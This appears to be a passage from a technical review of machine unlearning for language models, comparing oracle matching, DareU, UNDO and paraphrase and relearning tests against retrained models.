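Running the small models alongside the large one increases computation by about twice the ratio of a small model's size to the large model's, or 25% here. Matching removes this extra computation. Fine-tuning two small models takes far less computation than fitting datamodels, but the developer has to repeat it for each new forget set. The small and large models should share a vocabulary. When Merchant and Levy used small models from other families and translated between vocabularies, the best overall score on TOFU was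 0.59, lower than gradient ascent's.

Pretraining data is harder, because one of the small models must be trained without the forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE's Harry Potter task because they would have had to pretrain such a model from scratch. The developer must also know which documents to leave out. Jha and colleagues found lines from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and their examples from around the web include a code file and a restaurant review. A small model trained without the official lyrics would still learn many of the lines. A large model may also have memorized a rare passage that neither small model learned. The two small models would then not differ on that passage, so no value of α would remove it.

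### Training against an attribution score

Lu and colleagues don't predict the retrained model's outputs at all. Their method, DareU, trains a model until a classifier can no longer tell that its answers draw on the forget set. They consider a model fine-tuned on data from several owners, one or more of whom ask for their data to be removed. Retraining-based attribution and influence functions would take too much computation, so they use the classifier's output as a substitute for an attribution score. The procedure has five steps:

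1. Train a small language model to recognize which owner each training text came from, then freeze it. For Llama 2, this classifier has 1.1 billion weights.
2. Have the model that needs to unlearn write its own answers to questions from the forget set.
3. Show the classifier each answer in about 15 stages, adding more of the text each time. At every stage, its attribution score s is the probability that the text came from the owner who asked for removal.
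4. Turn each score into a reward, with low scores earning more, and use reinforcement learning to make the tokens that led to better rewards more likely.
5. Alternate these updates with training that keeps the model's token probabilities on retained questions close to the original model's.

The reward at each stage is ln(1 − s) / 1.05, where s is the score, with a minimum of −1. A score of 0.1 gives a reward of −0.10, a score of 0.5 gives −0.66, and any score above about 0.65 gives −1. Each token receives the average of the stage rewards up to that point. If an answer starts with general wording that scores 0.1 and then names the forgotten book, which raises the score to 0.9, the average falls from −0.10 to −0.55 by the end of the second stage. A small penalty for moving the model's token probabilities away from their earlier values discourages abrupt changes.

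The reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the rewards with a second network's predictions. It raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Its objective stops improving once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value when the model generated the answer.

Lu and colleagues tested DareU on TOFU's 10% forget set and on 8,000 paper abstracts from 20 subject categories, with one category of 400 abstracts as the forget set. The table again shows how much of the true wording each model reproduced (ROUGE-L recall). Scores closer to the retrained model's are better.

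| | Llama 2, TOFU | Qwen3, TOFU | Llama 2, abstracts | Qwen3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set: retrained | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Forget set: DareU | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Retain set: retrained | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Retain set: DareU | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| DareU's time, as a share of retraining | 39% | 35% | 20% | 19% |

DareU had the best score in all four cases on a combined measure of closeness to the retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match. With Llama 2 on TOFU, it scored 0.82, and the next best method scored 0.61. The results on abstracts were much weaker. DareU's models still reproduced more than twice as much forgotten wording as the retrained models and had lost about a fifth of their wording on the retain set.

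DareU is also slow for an unlearning method, because the model generates answers one token at a time. With Llama 2 on TOFU, it took 471 seconds, compared with 31 for gradient ascent and 1,224 for retraining. On the abstracts, it used 123 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as retraining.

About 4% of DareU's answers to forget questions were gibberish, far fewer than for gradient ascent, SCRUB or NPO. Lu and colleagues argue that their objective doesn't favour gibberish, and in their example the repeated "keen" gets a worse attribution score than the retrained model's fluent answer. On average, though, gradient ascent's gibberish scored 0.013, which is better than the 0.324 for DareU's answers. Optimising the score alone would therefore favour gibberish. The training on retained questions and the limits on each update probably do more to keep DareU's text fluent. In the same test,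 gradient ascent combined with a retain loss produced no gibberish.

The classifier estimates whose text an answer resembles, whereas a datamodel or MAGIC estimates how retraining would change the answer. When Lu and colleagues added noise that cut the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 49%, the combined score fell only from 0.82 to 0.77. DareU is therefore robust to a poor classifier, but this also suggests that accurate attribution contributes little to its success.

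A target of zero is the same for every example, so a developer needs neither an oracle nor a prediction for each output. But many different answers score near zero, and the retrained model's answer is only one of them. The developer also can't use the target to decide when to stop training. On TOFU, Llama 2 reproduced 0.41 of the forgotten wording after one pass through the data, 0.32 after two and 0.27 after three, while the retrained model reproduced 0.38. One pass was the right amount of training here, but a developer could learn that only by comparing the results with the retrained model's.

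Unlearning should not aim for zero reproduction of the forgotten wording when the retain set contains the same facts. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding 400 paraphrases of the forgotten examples to the retain set. The retrained model then reproduced 0.56 of the forgotten wording, because it had learned the facts from the paraphrases. DareU's model reproduced 0.45, while a model given ordinary training on the retain set came closer to the retrained model, at 0.60. Accurately predicting the retrained model's outputs would have left those facts in place.

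## What a language model still knows after its outputs match

The text methods in the previous section used estimated targets or none at all, so a poor target could explain why a model fell short. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* removed this source of error by matching small language models to true oracles. The team ran two versions of the experiment:

- **Language.** The original model, with 100 million weights, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and had to forget Korean. The oracle trained only on the English.
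- **Arithmetic.** The original model, with 300 million weights, learned all four operations along with English text, and had to forget multiplication and division. The oracle saw only addition, subtraction and English.

They fine-tuned each original model to reproduce its oracle's token probabilities on both the retained and the forgotten material. This took far more training than the short runs on image classifiers. Training covered a full pass through mixed English and Korean text for the language model and 1,000 steps for the arithmetic model, as many as in its original training. In both cases, the KL divergence from the oracle approached zero. For comparison, they also trained randomly initialized students on the same oracle outputs.

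The team then tested relearning by training each model on the forgotten material for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The matched models regained Korean and multiplication much faster than the oracles did, at every learning rate. The students that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracles. The Korean test used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the original training data. They scored the models on new text and new problems, so memorizing the relearning data can't explain the fast recovery.

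The forgotten material was half of the language model's training data, whereas a typical deletion request covers a tiny fraction. A few documents might leave weaker traces. But the experiment shows that a model can agree almost perfectly with an oracle and still relearn differently.

### The same outputs from different weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output on a forgotten input is a · b, where b detects a useful pattern, such as a feature of Korean grammar, and a passes the result to the output. The original model outputs 1 and the oracle outputs 0. Oracle matching has brought a down to 0 but left b at 1. In the oracle, a is also 0, but b is only 0.1 because its training never required the pattern. The matched model and the oracle now train to output 1, with the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5.

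| Relearning step | Matched model's output | Oracle's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.028 |

Each step changes a in proportion to b, so the matched model recovers quickly by reconnecting a pattern detector it still has. More oracle matching would not have removed the detector, because the updates stop once the output equals the target. This prevents overshooting, but it also means oracle matching can stop while traces of the forget set remain.

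Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026). For any model, they construct another with identical outputs on every input. The second model's hidden layer also contains all the features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. No score based on outputs can distinguish the two models, even one that measures distance from a retrained model. A perfect KLoM score therefore can't establish that the forget set has left no trace in the weights.

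They also give the example of an image classifier that had learned a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it choose a label set by an attacker. Editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger worked again after one to ten training steps. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the backdoor, while the same step had almost no effect on a clean model.

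Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest comparing an unlearned model's hidden layers with those of several retrained models, by measuring how well a simple classifier can separate forgotten from retained data at each layer. The target is the retrained models' score rather than zero, because a retrained model's layers may still distinguish a class it wasn't trained on if that class resembles others it was trained on. This test also requires retrained models, so it is easier to use in research than for a real deletion request.

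### The cost of removing the traces

A student with random weights resists relearning, but training one takes about as much compute as training a model from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes a cheaper method called UNDO:

1. Unlearn with an ordinary method.
2. Damage a copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains 95% of that model's performance on retained material, or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

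The damage follows the formula

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise,

where α is between 0 and 1 and β sets the size of the noise. Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both α and β to 1 is the same as starting from random weights. A higher α makes the model more resistant but requires more repair. With α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test. Matching the resistance of a retrained model took 60–80% of the compute of retraining.

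That is a large part of the compute that unlearning is supposed to save. Oracle matching on image classifiers used less than 5%, not counting the compute for the targets. UNDO's other advantage is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. This helps a developer remove an ability whose sources are scattered through an unsorted corpus, but it helps less with a deletion request, where the data is already identified.

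UNDO also copies its unlearned teacher's outputs. In these tests, the teacher had learned to spread its probability evenly across tokens on forgotten material. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, close to the 12.45 nats of a uniform guess among 256,000 tokens. The final model could therefore resist relearning as an oracle does but still produce different outputs from the oracle.

The method was harder to apply to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion weights. The team had enough compute to repair it on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training data. Its accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, to 37% with α = 0.35, and to 25%, the rate of random guessing, with α = 0.6. The team expects developers with more compute and the original data to do better, but has not tested this.

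### Agreement on tested phrasings

In the Korean experiment, outputs matched across a large body of text. Most unlearning tests for language models use far fewer prompts. A model can match an oracle on those prompts and still reveal the forgotten fact when someone rephrases the question. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much the phrasing matters.

The researchers taught a pretrained model eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. The training data stated each fact in several phrasings and included ordinary Wikipedia text. They then built a retrained reference by repeating the training without the four forget facts. They did this with five seeds for each of nine models, which came from five families and had 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. From the resulting 45 combinations of model and seed, they produced 820 unlearned candidates.

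The usual score for a candidate is its KL divergence from the retrained model on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung also tested paraphrases that appeared in neither. For candidates with adequate scores, the loss on these paraphrases averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never learned, a difference that makes the right answer about 17 times as likely.

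The experiment compared gradient ascent and NPO with methods that try to return the model to its state before it learned the forget facts. One of these, output reversion, fine-tunes the current model toward the earlier model's outputs on the forget facts and toward its own current outputs on the retained facts. Another trains a separate model on the forget facts alone and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the current model. The table gives each group's approximate KL divergence from the retrained model on the tested phrasings, in nats.

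| Test | Reversion | Gradient ascent and NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 2–4 | 5–7 |
| TOFU | 0.1 | 0.7–1.2 |

Gradient ascent and NPO stayed further from the retrained model even after a search over 32 settings. They raised the loss on the forget facts well above the retrained model's. The term meant to protect the retained facts drove the loss on them towards zero, far below the retrained model's.

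However, the table uses the same score that missed the knowledge in the paraphrases. When Yang and Yeung tested for that knowledge directly, they rejected 77–87% of the candidates from output reversion, gradient ascent and NPO. Subtracting weight changes or switching off selected weights worked better on new phrasings but did more damage to the retained facts. Only 38 of the 820 candidates passed their final standard, which covered both problems. Switching off weights did best, with 16 of 100 candidates passing, while no candidate from output reversion passed.

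Output reversion is the closest of these methods to oracle matching, since its targets for the forget facts come from a model that never saw those facts. The targets should be roughly right, so the more likely problem is that output reversion matched them in too few contexts. A developer could add more phrasings, although each would need its own targets. More phrasings would not solve the relearning problem, because the Korean model still had it after matching its oracle on a whole corpus.

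### How close a match can be

Retraining is a random process, so different runs can produce different models. Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining three times for one combination in each model family and compared the losses on individual facts. For each family, they took the 90th percentile of the gap between runs as the difference that retraining alone could produce.

| | Gap between retrainings (nats) | Ratio of probabilities |
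|---|---|---|
| Smallest of the five families | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| Median | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Largest | 2.92 | 18.5 |

For the median family, a candidate that differs from a single retrained model by less than 0.93 nats on a fact could be mistaken for another retrained model. In the florist example, underestimating the forget set's influence left the probability of "florist" at 0.36 instead of 0.11. That is an error of 1.2 nats, larger than the usual gap between retrainings but well within the range for the Qwen models, whose retrainings varied most.

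The 2.82 nats of remaining knowledge are also slightly less than the Qwen figure of 2.92. But the first figure is an average over hundreds of results, while the Qwen figure describes individual facts, which chance affects much more. The confidence interval for the average, 2.48 to 3.16 nats, is far from zero. The gaps between retrainings are less certain because they come from only three runs per family. Individual answers can also vary much more, as the videographer answer did across the three oracles of Cho and colleagues.

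Using more oracles can reveal smaller errors in an unlearning algorithm, because the error in their average shrinks as one over the square root of their number. But even with many oracles, it isn't meaningful for one unlearned model to match an individual oracle more closely than the oracles match each other.

A fixed threshold can also be so strict that the retrained model fails it. Yang and Yeung first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts and set a similar limit on how much a model changed after relearning. The retrained model met the full standard in only 1 of 45 combinations. Even the original model, which had learned all the retained facts, exceeded the 0.5-nat limit in 41. Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the retrained model's results and the differences between runs. With these new limits, at least one candidate passed in 15 combinations.

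In those 15, the candidates closest to the retrained model on tested phrasings were on average 5.17 nats away from it on paraphrases, while the candidates chosen by the new standard were 0.80 nats away. Yang and Yeung caution that this comparison is unfair because the new standard selects for closeness on paraphrases. The 5.17-nat gap is still strong evidence against choosing a model by its results on tested phrasings alone.

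Testing with paraphrases can't detect everything either. Yang and Yeung left the original model's weights unchanged and subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers. The result passed every output test in 12 of the 45 combinations.

### Facts the retrained model can infer

The invented facts were arbitrary, so a model that never trained on them could predict them no better than chance. Many real facts are easier to predict from the retain set. TOFU's answers were also partly predictable, even though GPT-4 invented the authors. Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without 20 of the 200 authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, versus about 8 nats on similar new questions that no model had trained on. A test that required forgotten answers to look like never-learned ones rejected all 16 unlearned candidates in each of three seeds.

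That test would have been the wrong standard, because raising the loss to 8 nats would take a model at least 6 nats past the retrained one. Yang and Yeung attribute the retrained model's low loss to the style of the answers, which it can learn from the other 180 authors. As in the earlier TOFU example, it may predict most of an answer's wording and still invent the book title. A low loss on the whole answer therefore doesn't show that the model knows the fact.

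Choosing a candidate without an oracle also has a provable limit. Suppose a developer sees the same candidates, losses on forgotten and never-learned facts, and relearning results in two situations. The oracle's loss on the forgotten fact is low in the first situation, because the retained data reveal the fact, and high in the second, because they don't. Any fixed rule based on this evidence picks the same candidate both times. If no candidate is close enough to both oracles, the rule must be wrong in at least one situation.

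This theorem formalizes the missing targets problem. It doesn't rule out data attribution, because datamodels and MAGIC also use information about how training on particular data changes the outputs. Yang and Yeung instead put the relevant retained evidence in the earlier model's prompt and measured its loss on the forgotten fact. The resulting estimates of how much the oracle's loss should rise had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true values, but an average error of 1.7 nats. The estimates can therefore show whether a fact is inferable, but they are only rough targets.

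### Text that returns after retraining

A retrained model can reproduce a deleted text word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 sequences this way. After they deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and retrained from scratch, the new models still completed up to 40% of them.

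One of the surviving sequences contains a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, followed by an offer of its crest and coat of arms. A model could learn the template from pages about other families and copy the surname from the prompt. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data for every surviving sequence they looked up. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set up the same experiment with another model, found that many memorized sequences were software licenses and other boilerplate.

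When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter, deleting any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence, only about 1% of the sequences survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter removed 31% of the training data, much more than looser deletion did. For songs and books, even a complete search for copies may miss some sources. Jha and colleagues found that about a fifth of one new song appeared, in runs of seven words, in a corpus collected before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

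Private information can also return through inference. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe a model retrained without one person's records. If a user supplies that person's address and demographics, the model may still infer something about their health from the records of similar people. They therefore distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing information in its outputs, and argue that neither guarantees the other.

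### What removing influence promises

One reply to these results is that unlearning was only meant to remove the influence of certain data, not to guarantee ignorance or resistance to relearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the part about ignorance. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a specified forget set. If the retain set contains the same information, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to use it. On this view, the TOFU and verbatim-completion results are a reason to use something else, such as an output filter, when the goal is to keep a text from appearing, but they don't show that unlearning failed.

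This part of the reply is right. The part about relearning is only half right, because removing influence does require the model to resist relearning as much as a retrained model would. The formal definition of approximate unlearning covers every property a model can have, including "reaches a low loss on Korean after 500 training steps". If every matched model had this property and no retrained model did, the definition's inequalities would hold only with δ = 1, which would allow any result. Yoon and colleagues likewise see a sign of remaining influence when fine-tuning restores information that it would not restore in a retrained model.

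A developer could choose a weaker definition that compares only outputs, and the Korean model would come close to meeting it. Whether that is enough depends on the developer's goal.

| Goal | Fast relearning | Knowledge in other phrasings | Knowledge from the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond like the retrained model, with no fine-tuning by users | no effect | defeats the goal | no effect |
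| Remove the forget set's influence from the weights | defeats the goal | defeats the goal | no effect |
| Never reproduce a protected text | matters if users can fine-tune | defeats the goal | defeats the goal |
| Remove a hazardous ability from a model people can download | defeats the goal | defeats the goal | defeats the goal |

The damage from fast relearning of a private fact also depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who must fine-tune on the fact itself already knows it. The risk is greater if training on related material brings back facts the attacker doesn't know. In the Korean and arithmetic tests, the models recovered general abilities in this way, improving on new examples, but the tests did not cover individual facts.

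Neither *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* nor Yang and Yeung used targets predicted by data attribution. Better predictions are unlikely to help against relearning, because the Korean and arithmetic models already had true targets. For paraphrases, the result would depend on how many phrasings a developer could feasibly predict targets for, and on how well the matching carried over to other phrasings.

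A developer could also train a student with random weights to imitate the model produced by datamodel matching. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found that such students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, even when the teachers came from ordinary unlearning methods, without an oracle. Students of weaker teachers benefited less. The arithmetic student least resistant to relearning had a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the forgotten problems and only 62% of the retained ones. Nobody appears to have tried this with datamodel matching, and training the student would take about as much compute as the retraining that datamodel matching is meant to avoid.
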